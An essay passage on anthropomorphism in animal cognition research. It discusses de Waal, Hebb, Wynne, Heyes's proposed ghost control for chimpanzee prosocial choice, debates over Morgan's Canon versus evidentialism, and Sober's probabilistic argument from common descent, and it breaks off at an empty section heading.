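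A behaviourist would say that the visitors' shrieks had rewarded Georgia for spraying. This sounds more cautious than talk of mischief, but it doesn't allow for a plan, and de Waal objected that researchers rarely explain human conduct by reward and punishment alone. His objection works against someone who concludes that Georgia had no plan, but not against someone who says that nobody yet knows whether she had one.

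In a passage quoted in *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It*, de Waal wrote that the closer a species is to humans, the more anthropomorphism helps us understand it and the greater the danger of anthropodenial. With distant species, he thought anthropomorphism was the greater risk, partly because we share essentially the same senses with apes and so can form some idea of how things appear to them. We can barely imagine how things appear to a bat, which finds its way by reflected sound, or to a star-nosed mole, which feels its way through mud with 22 tentacles around its nostrils.

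This limit separates de Waal from Romanes. *What are Animals?* (Wynne, 2007) quotes Romanes conceding that the analogy with human minds weakens as we move down to ants and bees. He applied it even to them because he thought the only alternative was to "refuse to think about the subject at all". De Waal made broad claims too. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin*, he believed that every human emotion has a parallel in animals. He called this his personal view, and a parallel can be fairly loose.

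### Disciplined anthropomorphism

De Waal wanted scientists to treat the human interpretation as a starting point. He gave the example of chimpanzees that raise a false alarm, which draws attention away from food theft or forbidden sex. A researcher who suspects deception can work out what evidence would demonstrate it, and then look for that evidence. De Waal also expected observers to know the species. A chimpanzee that runs at another with loud grunts may look aggressive to a newcomer, but primatologists know that chimpanzees often grunt when they meet and embrace.

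The ethologist Gordon Burghardt recommends a method he calls critical anthropomorphism. Researchers ask what they would do in the animal's place, answer using what biologists know about its senses, physiology and ecology, and then test the answer. In naive anthropomorphism, people attribute human thoughts to the animal without noticing, or without testing whether they are right. The psychologist Edward Tolman had worked in much the same way as Burghardt. In 1938 he wrote that he would go on imagining what he would do if he were a rat, and would then try to turn what he imagined into rules or equations.

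Burghardt also warns of "anthropomorphism by omission", in which a researcher attributes human traits to animals by forgetting that animals perceive the world differently. For example, the grunts of vervet monkeys all sounded alike to human listeners, who supposed that the grunts carried no particular meaning. In 1982 Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth found that the monkeys distinguish four signals among them. The earlier listeners had assumed that the monkeys heard the grunts as humans do, and so had underestimated what the monkeys were communicating.

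The philosopher John Andrew Fisher distinguished two mistakes that critics may have in mind when they call a claim anthropomorphic. Categorical anthropomorphism is attributing to an animal a trait it could not have at all, while situational anthropomorphism is attributing one it could have but doesn't in the case at hand. George Henry Lewes, whom the *Oxford English Dictionary* credits with first applying the word to animals, made the categorical charge when he objected to talk of "vision" in molluscs, which he believed could barely sense light. Someone who says that a grinning rhesus monkey is happy may be making only the situational mistake, since rhesus monkeys may well be happy at other times.

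The two charges require different evidence. A critic making the categorical charge needs evidence about the whole species. As Andrews argues in *How to Study Animal Minds* (2020), nobody can know that a trait is uniquely human without first looking for it in other animals, so the charge can't be a reason not to look. The sceptics about Binti made a situational charge. De Waal's reports of consolation among apes are evidence that apes are capable of sympathy, but much weaker evidence that Binti acted out of sympathy in that exhibit.

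### Sorting behaviour into kinds

Andrews also argues that researchers can't do without everyday psychological terms. One chimpanzee covers his fear grin with his hand in front of a competitor. Another goes only for food that a dominant chimpanzee can't see. The movements have nothing in common, but a researcher groups them together because both look like ways of dealing with what another chimpanzee can see. Only then can she ask whether chimpanzees know that others have a different point of view. Similarly, only the suspicion of deception connects de Waal's example of a false alarm that covers a theft with one that covers a mating.

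Technical terms don't remove the dependence. Andrews notes that "affiliative relationship" comes from "friendship" and "aversive" from "fear" and "dislike". She also thinks that separate vocabularies for humans and other organisms can obstruct comparison, and gives an example from botany. Monica Gagliano repeatedly dropped *Mimosa pudica* plants, which fold their leaves when disturbed. After a while they stopped folding when dropped, but still folded in response to other disturbances. Gagliano called this learning. By 2013, ten journals had rejected her paper, which she said was because of that word and not any lack of rigour. One scientist suggested "habituation" instead, although psychologists class habituation as a form of learning.

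This is a good argument against banning the terms, but it doesn't show that they apply. Two behaviours that look like hiding could have unrelated causes, and the researcher would then have to split the category. Andrews accepts this. She treats everyday psychology as the starting point for research, and expects researchers to refine or drop its concepts as they learn more.

### Hebb's chimpanzees

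An earlier generation of researchers at Yerkes tried to do without emotional terms, as the psychologist D. O. Hebb described in *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946). Staff had observed all but two of the colony's 30 adolescent and adult chimpanzees daily for 6 to 19 years. For two years, researchers recorded what the adults did in a formal experiment, hoping to describe differences in temperament objectively. They ended up with "an almost endless series of specific acts" in which they could find no order. Yet when staff used frankly human terms, they could describe each animal quickly, and a newcomer given these descriptions could handle the chimpanzees more safely.

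Hebb then worked out what the terms meant in practice. Staff called a chimpanzee shy if it avoided strangers but not people it knew. They called it nervous if sudden noises or movements startled it more easily than usual. "Fear" meant that it avoided a particular object or place. So a new keeper who heard that a chimpanzee was shy could expect it to avoid him but still approach colleagues it knew.

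Hebb's most revealing case involved two chimpanzees that attacked people. The staff said that Bimba was friendly but quick-tempered, and that Pati hated humans. They remembered Bimba's attacks as open and provoked, and Pati's as stealthy. But when someone kept a record, Bimba made more unprovoked attacks than Pati, and fairly often lured people within reach by seeming friendly. (Hebb didn't make much of the totals, because Bimba's friendliness gave her more chances to attack.) The attacks themselves did not reliably differ. The animals differed in how they behaved the rest of the time, when Bimba sought out contact and petting and Pati seldom did. "Anger" and "hatred" summed up years of behaviour, although the people using the words believed they were describing what they saw in the attack.

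The staff declined to name an emotion more often than they named one. Frank, an exceptionally friendly chimpanzee, once spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's forearm, then suddenly bit into it. The staff discussed the attack repeatedly but never settled on an explanation. Hebb took such refusals as evidence that the staff named an emotion only when they recognised a long-term pattern they already knew from people.

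Hebb's evidence shows that human terms captured patterns in chimpanzee behaviour that the act-by-act records missed. It is weaker evidence that only human terms can capture them, because Hebb went on to restate the terms as relations between an animal's present and usual behaviour, which an objective record could include. He also gave no figures for how often predictions based on the labels were correct. The staff's false memory of the attacks shows that a label can distort what people think they have observed.

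Hebb defined an emotion as a state of the nervous system, inferred from behaviour, that makes certain actions more likely. He explicitly excluded consciousness from the definition, so he didn't claim to have shown what chimpanzees feel. He also doubted that fear and rage were separate mechanisms. Still, he gives some support to de Waal's view of close relatives. Individual signals often differ between the species, and a chimpanzee may scream just because food is coming. Hebb thought the likeness to humans becomes clear only in the larger pattern, and he reported that observers became convinced of it over months. He added that people who had lived with dogs all their lives did not anthropomorphise them to the same degree. He conceded that suggestion might explain part of this.

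### Whether mental terms explain anything

Clive Wynne rejects even the disciplined kinds of anthropomorphism. He argues that people who explain behavior with mental terms commit the nominalist fallacy, the belief that naming something explains it. His example is a dog that cowers when its owner comes home and finds something broken. The owner says the dog feels remorse, but Wynne replies that the word explains and predicts nothing. He has noticed that puppies don't cower at damage until someone has scolded them over it at least once, and that a sensitive dog may cower over damage it didn't do. So he suggests that the dog has come to associate broken objects with scolding, and responds with its species' typical submissive posture. If so, experimenters should find other known effects of conditioning, such as blocking, in which an animal that already expects an outcome from one signal learns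 little about a second signal presented with it.

Wynne's explanation is plausible, but his example undermines his general claim. If the dog cowered out of remorse, it should cower when it did the damage but not when somebody else did. The remorse hypothesis therefore makes a prediction, and Wynne's observation that some dogs cower either way is evidence against the hypothesis.

In *Conditioned Anti-anthropomorphism* (2007), Goodrich and Allen answer that none of Wynne's opponents thinks a label is an explanation. They say mental terms can be used to supply hypotheses, to name something to investigate, or to explain behaviour, and that de Waal and Burghardt would accept the third use only after experiments had supported it. Wynne had also complained that mental terms refer to non-material causes. Goodrich and Allen reply that many scientists take mental states to be brain states, and that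 a term's past association with souls is no reason to reject it. Physicists kept the term "Big Bang" even though Fred Hoyle had coined it to mock the theory.

They challenged Wynne to look at actual experiments, and Wynne (2007), in *Anthropomorphism and its Discontents*, discussed three of their examples. In one, Sarah Brosnan and de Waal had reported that monkeys refused a poor reward when they saw another monkey get a better one for the same effort, and interpreted this as a sense of fairness. But the experiment had a control condition in which the better food was visible and no other monkey was present. By Wynne's account, the monkeys refused just as often in that condition, so seeing better food could explain the refusals. He thought the researchers had missed what their own control showed because they had fairness in mind.

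Wynne was less convincing about Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow that bent aluminium strips into tools to get food. Alex Weir and Alex Kacelnik thought she had learned too quickly for reinforcement to be the whole explanation. Wynne answered that the speed of learning is a free parameter in most learning models, so no speed can rule them out. But if a model is compatible with any speed, Betty's speed can't be evidence for it either. His better point was that, as Weir and Kacelnik admitted, she nearly always tried the unbent strip first, which a crow that understood the problem would have less reason to do.

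The third experiment concerned wild crows that made longer leaf tools for deeper holes. Wynne had little objection to its occasional mental language, because the researchers had defined their terms well enough to test. By the end he objected only to mental terms that nobody can tie to observable behaviour. He said that if his own approach to the dog counted as critical anthropomorphism, he and Burghardt disagreed only about names. He also accepted that his objection could extend to human cognitive science. This makes his position more consistent, but it means the objection is no longer a reason to treat animals differently from people.

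### A conclusion or a first hypothesis

Most of this case concerns how researchers find hypotheses and describe behaviour. Burghardt accordingly asks critics to judge the science itself rather than how its hypotheses arose. De Waal goes further, using kinship to argue which hypothesis is probably true. The Scientist's *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence* objects that he treats mental continuity as a fact to illustrate rather than a hypothesis to test. The objection is unfair to his proposal about deception, in which he calls for tests, but reasonable where he infers a gorilla's "complex, and familiar, inner life" from a single rescue.

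Similarities between humans and other animals can also change how we explain human behaviour. In *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (2023), Zentall describes pigeons that show sunk-cost behaviour, much like people who keep working on a failing project, and that favour a poor bet in a way that resembles human gambling. He suggests that simple mechanisms may underlie such behaviour in people too. So even if Binti and a human rescuer acted from the same process, it might be simpler than what most people mean by compassion.

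Evolutionary continuity is a good reason to test the human-like hypothesis early in apes, and perhaps to give it better starting odds than it would have for a pigeon. It doesn't justify accepting that hypothesis when another fits the data equally well. Researchers could test Georgia by letting some visitors watch her at the spigot, having others arrive later, and asking them all to keep still and not point. If she understands what each visitor has seen, she should be less inclined to spray those who watched her. If she has only learned that people who point at her will dodge, she should try to spray them all. Even if she were less inclined to spray the watchers, she might only have learned from past visitors that people who watch her at the spigot are hard to surprise.

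## The case for no standing default

Suppose someone ran that test on Georgia, and she was less likely to spray the visitors who had watched her. We would attribute this to a rule she had learned from past visitors under the difference default, or to an understanding of what each visitor saw under the similarity default. Under Fitzpatrick's policy, evidentialism, we would instead accept whichever explanation all the evidence supports best, and suspend judgement when it supports none over the others.

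His rule applies in both directions. We shouldn't endorse an explanation by one cognitive process, "whether this be lower or higher" on Morgan's scale, if the evidence gives us no reason to prefer it to another. By evidence he means anything that bears on the question, including an animal's brain, its way of life and what its relatives can do. An evidentialist can therefore still presume that fruit flies lack metacognition, but can't extend that presumption to animals in general.

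A researcher can accept an explanation that is clearly more plausible on balance than its rivals, even if she can't rule them all out. Fitzpatrick thinks Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk asked too much when they demanded results that nobody could interpret another way.

### Why not lean the other way?

Defenders of the Canon usually say that it offsets a human habit of seeing minds like our own everywhere. Fitzpatrick replies that neutrality is enough to guard against this habit. A researcher who suspends judgement about Georgia hasn't credited her with too much, and concluding that Georgia lacks the ability would only add the risk of the opposite mistake.

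A defender of the Canon could answer that people can try to be neutral and still fail. Someone who knows that her bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy subtracts two kilos, because reading it more carefully wouldn't help. If people can't help seeing human motives in apes, deliberately leaning the other way might similarly correct judgements that they wrongly believe to be neutral.

The subtraction works because she knows the size and direction of the error. Dewey, who considers this defence of the Canon, doubts that anyone knows either for comparative psychologists, whose training may have left them with the opposite bias. Dewey also points out that the Canon ranks the possible explanations in advance and that the researcher must take the first that fits. The researcher's sympathies may still affect which behaviour she studies and how she describes it, but they have little influence on which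 explanation she accepts. So the rule is likely to outweigh her bias instead of cancelling it.

A good control doesn't have this drawback. The test that exposed Clever Hans would have vindicated a horse that really could do sums.

The philosopher Mike Dacey objects to defaults of every kind, including ones that favour similarity. In *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, a 2018 conference paper whose argument he developed in a 2023 journal article, he starts from the habit of treating the simpler theory like the null hypothesis in a statistical test. He thinks this confuses a claim about measurements with a claim about minds. Some crows drop nuts on roads and come back for the cracked ones, a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain statistical testing. A researcher might test the hypothesis that approaching cars make no difference to how often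 the crows drop nuts. If she rejects it, the crows may understand that cars crack nuts, or they may only have learned that dropping nuts near cars gets them food. If she fails to reject it, the crows may still understand, but the traffic may have scared them. The hypothesis of no difference that her test needs doesn't commit her to a default theory of crow minds.

Dacey also complains that a default has the same privilege whether it is ahead "by an inch or a mile". This objection applies even to Irina Mikhalevich's milder proposal to make the best-evidenced hypothesis the default. Suppose that earlier evidence makes association 51% likely in one species and 99% likely in another, with a single rival explanation in each, so that association is the default in both. A new experiment in each species then gives a result four times as likely under the rival explanation as under association. By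 Bayes' theorem, the rival becomes about 79% likely in the first species and only 4% likely in the second. A researcher who asks only whether the default has been overturned will miss most of that difference. If she lets the strength of the default vary with the evidence, she is using probabilities and no longer needs the default.

### Two ways to avoid an experiment

In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2012) criticises researchers on both sides. Some assume that an explanation by association is better than a more sophisticated one whenever both fit the evidence, which she calls simple-mindedness. Others report that animals "understand" something without considering association, which she calls association-blindness. In her view, both habits spare researchers the work of finding out which explanation is correct.

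Her example of association-blindness is an otherwise excellent experiment that Victoria Horner, de Waal and two colleagues published in 2011. Each of six female chimpanzees picked a token from a bucket that held two colours. One colour earned a slice of banana each for her and a partner in the next enclosure, and the other earned a slice for her alone. The chimpanzees chose the first colour significantly more often than the second, but chose at random in control trials with no partner next door. Horner's team took the results as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

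The team had wrapped the banana in paper that rustled loudly, so that a chimpanzee could hear when her partner got some. Heyes suggested the noise as another possible explanation. Each chimpanzee heard rustling just before she ate her own banana, so she may have come to like the sound, much as Pavlov's dogs came to respond to the bell. A token that fed both animals produced twice as much rustling as a token that fed only one, so the chimpanzee could have favoured it for the extra noise, without knowing or caring whether her partner ate. This also explains the control trials, since no rustling came from the empty enclosure.

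Heyes argues that association is a serious candidate because it is widespread and humans have kept it. Researchers have found blocking, one of its characteristic effects, in insects, molluscs and flatworms. In people, the efficiency of associative learning helps to predict IQ, even after allowing for working memory and processing speed. It would be odd if chimpanzees had lost associative learning. Yet *What can associative learning do for planning?* points out that students of animal behaviour often dismiss it or leave it out, although artificial intelligence programs that learn this way have beaten human masters at Go.

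None of this makes association the default explanation. Heyes considers the argument that sophisticated processes should be rare because they need large brains that use a lot of energy, and bring an extra benefit only in some environments. Even if that is right, chimpanzees have large brains and complicated social lives and are related to humans, so the same reasoning favours the more sophisticated explanation for them.

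### Working out what each account predicts

Heyes proposes instead to spell out both accounts until they predict different behaviour. The first four tests in the table come from her article. The last is an obvious addition that reverses the fourth.

| Test | If she likes the rustling | If she cares whether her partner eats |
|---|---|---|
| A partner is present and gets wrapped banana | Prefers the token that feeds both | The same |
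| No partner is present | No preference | No preference |
| The partner is a relative, a friend or a recent helper | Preference no stronger than usual | Stronger preference |
| Paper rustles next door, but she can see that her partner gets nothing | Preference continues | Preference disappears |
| She sees her partner get unwrapped banana, which makes no noise | Preference disappears | Preference continues |

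The first two tests show that the chimpanzees can succeed, but both accounts predict this. The accounts differ on the last two tests. A chimpanzee who likes the noise will keep "helping" a partner who gets nothing, and will stop helping one who eats quietly. One who cares about her partner should make neither mistake, as long as she can see what is happening.

Horner's team had in effect run the third test. They looked for an effect of kinship, friendship and recent favours and found none, which Heyes counts in favour of association. She admits that their measure may have been too coarse to pick up small differences. Also, the chimpanzee got her own banana whether or not she fed her partner, so even an animal that prefers its friends might have fed anyone.

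The rustling account also has a weakness, because it works only if the sound kept its appeal for the chimpanzee. Rustling from next door never brought her a second slice, so she had some opportunity to learn that it was worthless to her. These results seem to favour association slightly at most, and an evidentialist should wait for the fourth test, which Heyes calls a ghost control.

### Errors and limits as evidence

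The same reasoning underlies signature testing, which Taylor, Bastos and colleagues recommend for comparing minds of any kind in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022). Many different processes can produce the same behaviour, so they think researchers rely too much on whether an animal solves a problem. They would rather look for a signature, a pattern of errors, biases and limits that narrows down the processes that could be responsible. Taylor had already complained in a 2015 conference talk, *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, that a century of testing for success had produced much debate and little progress.

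The idea is not very new. When Morgan bounced a ball for Tony, the dog's mistake was more informative than his success, and Thomas and Noble's oddity test similarly relied on rats' first attempts. In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi doubts both that other researchers had overlooked the problem and that signature testing can solve its stronger version. Two different processes could in principle produce the same errors as well as the same successes, and no finite list of signatures rules that out. But a mistaken account is less likely to match an animal's errors across several tasks than the animal's success on one, and researchers need only enough signatures to separate the accounts they have thought of.

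The method is difficult in practice because it depends on researchers studying what animals can't do. Howard and Barron, in *Understanding the limits to animal cognition*, argue that finding the limits of animal minds is as important as finding their abilities, and that problems of interpretation, practice and publication have discouraged people from trying. In the survey by Farrar and colleagues described above, 29 of the 210 respondents gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for leaving studies unpublished. If those studies remain unpublished, other researchers can't use the animals' errors to distinguish between two accounts.

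Signature testing may also change the question researchers ask. The philosopher of science Marta Halina argues that an especially powerful form of associative learning can explain success on the standard tests of causal reasoning. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, she wants researchers to develop a richer set of hypotheses and test more aspects of how animals process information, rather than design harder tests to eliminate that explanation. Tobias Starzak and Russell Gray similarly propose asking which sources of causal information an animal can use, how it combines them and how flexibly it acts on the result. An animal might pick up the information by association but combine it in some other way, in which case "association or reasoning?" has no single answer.

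### Letting opposed defaults compete

Dewey, whose 2017 paper some catalogues list under Rumana, agrees that no individual researcher has good reason to prefer one default to the other. But she thinks researchers should keep their opposing defaults, because the field as a whole does better when those defaults compete.

Dewey builds on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that what is reasonable for a scientific community can differ from what is reasonable for each member. If everyone pursued the best-supported theory, nobody would develop the one that might replace it. She expects a community of comparative psychologists with both defaults to examine more hypotheses. She also expects researchers to work harder on the side that matches their hunches and to look harder for flaws in the other side's work. Her example is the debate over mindreading in animals, where each side has repeatedly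 shown that it could explain the other's latest evidence, which has driven the search for a better test.

This approach needs enough people on both sides of each question. Dewey uses a computer simulation by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon to answer the worry that one side might outnumber the other. Their simulated scientists explored a landscape in which height stood for the importance of what they could discover at each point. "Mavericks" sought unexplored ground, and "followers" kept to ground that others had covered. Mixed groups found the peaks fastest, and very unequal mixtures did about as well as equal ones. Dewey concedes that small research areas depend more on individuals, and she encourages people to join or start the missing side in those areas.

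The simulation supports her less than it might seem to, because its scientists differed in where they searched, while the two camps in comparative psychology also differ over what the same finding means. Others can see and use what a minority finds in neglected places, but they benefit from its different interpretation of a result only if they take that interpretation seriously. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, predicts that reviewers will keep attacking interpretations that break Morgan's Canon. If he is right, one camp's papers will have to satisfy reviewers from the other.

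For the competition to end, the two camps must also be able to agree on tests that would count against them, or each can keep explaining away the other's evidence. Somebody also has to judge the outcome. Dewey compares the camps to the prosecution and defence in a trial, neither of which has to be impartial for the court to reach the truth. But a trial also has a neutral jury, so the comparison supports biased advocates only alongside neutral judges. In science, the judges are reviewers, textbook writers and other readers. If they should follow the evidence without leaning either way, Dewey's proposal requires evidentialism for conclusions, even if it allows researchers to be partisan in the laboratory.

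### Objections to suspended judgement

Dewey objects to evidentialism because scientists can't work in a state of suspended judgement. They have to pick hypotheses to test, and they need some conviction to spend years on one. They also have to decide which rival explanations to control for. Horner's team controlled for the absence of a partner but not for the noise, presumably because they didn't think the noise was a likely explanation.

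Fitzpatrick's rule allows all of this, because it governs only which explanation researchers endorse. They can still pursue a hunch, as von Frisch did with the bees. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) similarly distinguishes the hypothesis about consciousness that best reflects current evidence from a working hypothesis that best advances research. It also warns that people may mistake the working hypothesis for the state of the field.

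A harder version of the objection concerns the starting odds. An evidentialist needs them even when there is little background evidence, and even odds aren't obviously neutral. If Georgia's behaviour could be explained by either understanding or a learned rule, each might get a probability of a half. But we could split the learned rule in two, one about people who watch and one about people who point. Giving all three explanations equal odds would lower the probability of understanding to a third, without any new evidence about Georgia. The best reply is probably to try several reasonable starting points. If they all lead to the same conclusion, the choice between them doesn't matter. If they don't, the evidence isn't yet strong enough to decide.

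Mercado agrees that the Canon produces unjustified verdicts about animal minds, but suspects that empiricism will usually produce "deadlocked juries", because most experiments are consistent with several interpretations. He may well be right about how often this will happen. But a deadlock accurately reflects weak evidence and shows the next researcher where to look, whereas after a verdict by default she may think the matter is closed. Mercado also observes that unsound methods can help a science progress, as when Romanes's anecdotes provoked Morgan and Thorndike to experiment. That is a reason to tolerate odd ways of finding hypotheses, which evidentialists already do.

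People who have to act can rely on probabilities without accepting either hypothesis, even though suspended judgement seems least helpful to them. Suppose a zookeeper is deciding whether to buy toys for an ape, and leaving it bored would be twenty times as bad as the expense of the toys. If the toys would prevent the boredom, she should buy them whenever the chance that the ape would otherwise be bored is above 5%. This approach fails if she can't estimate the chance even roughly. She then needs a rule of caution that evidentialism doesn't supply, and that rule would be a default chosen for the purpose of acting.

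Evidentialism differs from the restraining version of the Canon, under which we withhold a higher explanation while a lower one remains. Both rules would have stopped Horner's team from concluding that chimpanzees care about their partners' needs, but they lead to different conclusions when a lower explanation survives and predicts poorly. If the chimpanzees were not fooled by the ghost control and kept feeding partners who ate quietly, a determined critic could still invent an associative account of the results. Starzak and Gray, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think this is possible for any experimental outcome. On a strict reading of the restraining Canon, such an account would be enough to block the higher explanation. An evidentialist could accept the higher explanation because it had predicted the results, while the associative account could only be fitted to them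 afterwards.

The two rules also differ in whom they restrain. The restraining Canon requires Horner's team to rule out the rustling as an explanation, but it requires nothing of someone who wants to conclude that the chimpanzees were only after the noise. Under evidentialism, that person has to wait for the ghost control too.

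## Whether common descent makes a shared mind likely

Evidentialists count an animal's kinship with humans as evidence about its mind, so they need to know how strong that evidence is. De Waal thought that when closely related species behave alike, the same mental processes probably produce the behavior. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000), the philosopher Elliott Sober worked out when shared ancestry supports such a conclusion.

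Take some mental capacity that humans have, and call it M. Shared ancestry is a reason to credit chimpanzees with M if

P(chimpanzees have M | humans have M) > P(chimpanzees have M | humans lack M)

where P stands for probability and the bar means "given that". Humans do have M, so the right-hand side describes a case that never happened. Comparing the two sides tells us how much our knowledge of ourselves should change our opinion of chimpanzees. Sober's own inequality runs in the other direction, from the other species to us, and compares M with a rival mechanism that could produce the same behaviour. Both versions amount to saying that the two species are correlated.

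Philosophers used to object that reasoning from one's own mind to other minds generalises from a single case. Sober thinks the inference depends on whether a common cause links the minds, not on the size of the sample. Suppose there are two urns of coloured balls. We can learn something about the second urn from even one ball in the first if somebody filled both from the same sack, but nothing from a thousand balls if the urns' contents are unrelated. For humans and chimpanzees, the obvious candidate for a common cause is their common ancestor.

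Sober derives the inequality from three assumptions: a species is more likely to have M if its ancestor had M than if its ancestor lacked it, no outcome is certain or impossible, and two lineages evolve independently once they have split. He expects most biologists to agree that these conditions hold fairly generally, although independence fails when one lineage's evolution affects another's. The assumptions give the direction of the inequality but not the size of the difference, which depends on how M evolves.

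### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Two species split from an ancestor that had M with probability 0.5. Each branch has a 0.1 chance of losing M if the ancestor had it, or of gaining M if the ancestor lacked it.

Both species have M if the ancestor had it and neither lost it (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405), or if the ancestor lacked it and both gained it (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005). The probability that both have it is therefore 0.41. Humans have M with probability 0.5, so the probability that chimpanzees have it given that humans do is 0.41 ÷ 0.5, or 0.82. If humans lack M, the same method gives a probability of 0.18 that chimpanzees have it. The table adds two variations.

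| Chance the ancestor had M | Chance of change on each branch | Chance chimpanzees have M if humans have it | Chance chimpanzees have M if humans lack it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.7 |

The top row covers close relatives and a capacity that evolves slowly, when we have no idea beforehand whether the ancestor had it. De Waal's argument depends on this case. In the middle row, either the species separated long ago or the capacity comes and goes easily, so too much may have changed since the split for us to infer much from the human case. The bottom row covers a capacity that the ancestor almost certainly lacked, as it presumably lacked grammatical language. If humans have such a capacity, the odds are 11 to 1 that they gained it after the split, and chimpanzees would probably have had to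 gain it separately.

Because the two branches are alike, learning that humans have M also multiplies the odds that chimpanzees have it by this ratio, under Bayes' theorem. In the bottom row, this raises the probability from about 11% to about 17%. Kinship therefore counts in favour of similarity, but chimpanzees still probably lack M. Sober (2026) makes the same point about empathy in *Ockham's Razor*. Human empathy makes it more likely that our common ancestor with chimpanzees felt empathy, but it doesn't make it highly probable that the ancestor did, or that chimpanzees do.

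The bottom row also assumes that M is as easy to gain as to lose, which seems wrong for a complicated capacity. Suppose the chance of gaining M on a branch is only 0.001, while the chance of losing it stays at 0.1 and the chance that the ancestor had it stays at 0.01. Chimpanzees then have M with probability 0.81 if humans do, and 0.002 if humans don't, because M is so hard to gain that humans, if they have it, most likely inherited it. Carruthers's point that metacognition is demanding therefore lowers the starting odds for animals in general, but may strengthen the inference from humans to their closest relatives. That inference depends on whether M more probably arose before the split or on the human branch afterwards.

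### Counting evolutionary changes

De Waal argued from parsimony and did not estimate probabilities. Biologists who reconstruct family trees use a precise version of this idea, called cladistic parsimony, which favours the hypothesis that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Sparrows and robins have wings and crocodiles don't. If the ancestor of all three was wingless, a tree that groups the two birds together requires only one change, the evolution of wings, while a tree that groups robins with crocodiles requires at least two.

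Sober applied the method to minds. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees both comfort others in distress, that humans do so out of sympathy, and that some other mechanism could produce the same behaviour. If their early ancestors had neither mechanism and comforted nobody, one evolutionary change can explain sympathy in both species. At least two changes are needed if chimpanzees have the other mechanism instead, so de Waal is right about parsimony in this case.

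But if the early ancestors already comforted others through the other mechanism, sympathy has to evolve only once under either hypothesis. It arose before the split if both species have it, and after the split if only humans do, so counting evolutionary changes doesn't favour either hypothesis. The human lineage could also have added sympathy while keeping the older mechanism. A mother might comfort her child partly through an ancient response to crying and partly because she understands what is wrong. It is therefore a mistake to argue that a difference between the species would require one lineage to replace the cause of its behaviour.

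Sober finds the same tie when he asks whether chimpanzees have beliefs about beliefs. He assumes that this ability can evolve only in a lineage that already has beliefs about ordinary things. Each ability then has to evolve at least once, whether or not chimpanzees have both. Parsimony therefore supports agnosticism, whereas Morgan's Canon supports denying that chimpanzees have beliefs about beliefs. The tie breaks only if chimpanzees do something that beliefs about ordinary things would not produce.

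The argument also requires the behaviour to be homologous, meaning that both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Some ants make slaves, as humans have, but many species between them on the evolutionary tree don't, so the behaviour almost certainly evolved separately. Parsimony therefore gives no reason to think that ants do it for the same reasons as humans. A known difference between two species' brains can also undermine the argument. If human and chimpanzee brains produced comforting in physically different ways, the brain would have had to change twice on either hypothesis, and parsimony would favour neither. Chimpanzees might still feel sympathy, because two kinds of brain might both produce it.

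Even where counting evolutionary changes favours similarity, the count leaves out time. A change on a branch of 500 million years counts the same as one on a branch of six million, although the worked example suggests that branch length can make the difference between good evidence and almost none. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, Sober (2018) accepts that de Waal's hypothesis is more parsimonious, but says de Waal's further claim that this is enough to make it more probable is "dubious". Sober defends only the conclusion that a human trait raises the probability of the same trait in chimpanzees.

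### Behaviour first, understanding later

Daniel Povinelli, Jesse Bering and Steve Giambrone proposed that humans added a new mechanism to an old one, in a 2000 article quoted in Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"*. Under their "reinterpretation hypothesis", most of the striking social behaviours that humans share with other primates, including deception and reconciliation, evolved long before anyone could think about mental states. Humans later acquired that ability, they suggested, and began to reinterpret the old behaviours in terms of what others want and believe.

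Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, describe what a chimpanzee could do without the new ability to think about what others feel. It could see another chimpanzee purse its lips while its hair bristles, recognise a threat display, expect a charge and get out of the way. This is much more than a reflex, because it requires an abstract category of behaviour and a prediction, but it doesn't require any idea of what the other animal feels. A human watching the same display uses a similar category and also thinks that the animal is angry. Povinelli and Vonk compare this additional human ability to echolocation, which some bats have and their closest living relatives don't. Nobody regards that difference as a problem for the theory of evolution.

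Humans and chimpanzees may share a great deal of social behaviour whether or not chimpanzees understand minds. If so, the shared behaviour is about equally likely on both hypotheses and can't be evidence for either. The only evidence left is kinship, and its strength depends on when the understanding of minds arose.

Povinelli and Vonk think the ability to reason about mental states arose late, because the human lineage has changed much more than the chimpanzee lineage. In the human lineage, the pelvis changed shape for upright walking, the opposable toe disappeared, the brain tripled in size and language evolved. Sober shows that de Waal's rule that closer relatives are better guides follows if evolution runs at the same rate on different branches. If it ran much faster on the human branch, chimpanzees' minds could be more like gorillas' than like ours, even though chimpanzees are more closely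 related to us.

The list of changes is selective, however. Humans also kept many traits, including associative learning and, as de Waal pointed out, essentially the same senses as other apes. To estimate how likely it is that the understanding of minds is new, we would need to know whether it is more like the pelvis, which changed in humans, or the eye, which stayed much the same. The example of the bats doesn't show which. Povinelli and Vonk say that we can "easily imagine" that this understanding evolved only in humans. That answers someone who thinks evolution rules this out, but it doesn't make it probable.

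The hypothesis also needs to explain why the new ability spread. If early humans who understood minds behaved just like those who didn't, natural selection could not have favoured the ability. Sober reports that Povinelli and Giambrone, in reply, suggest it may have changed behaviour very little at first but made larger differences possible later. That is possible, since traits can spread by chance, but the explanation is stronger the more the ability helped the people who had it. A greater benefit should also mean greater effects on behaviour, which researchers could look for in chimpanzees, as experiments on chimpanzee mindreading have tried to do.

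### Do humans reason differently about relations?

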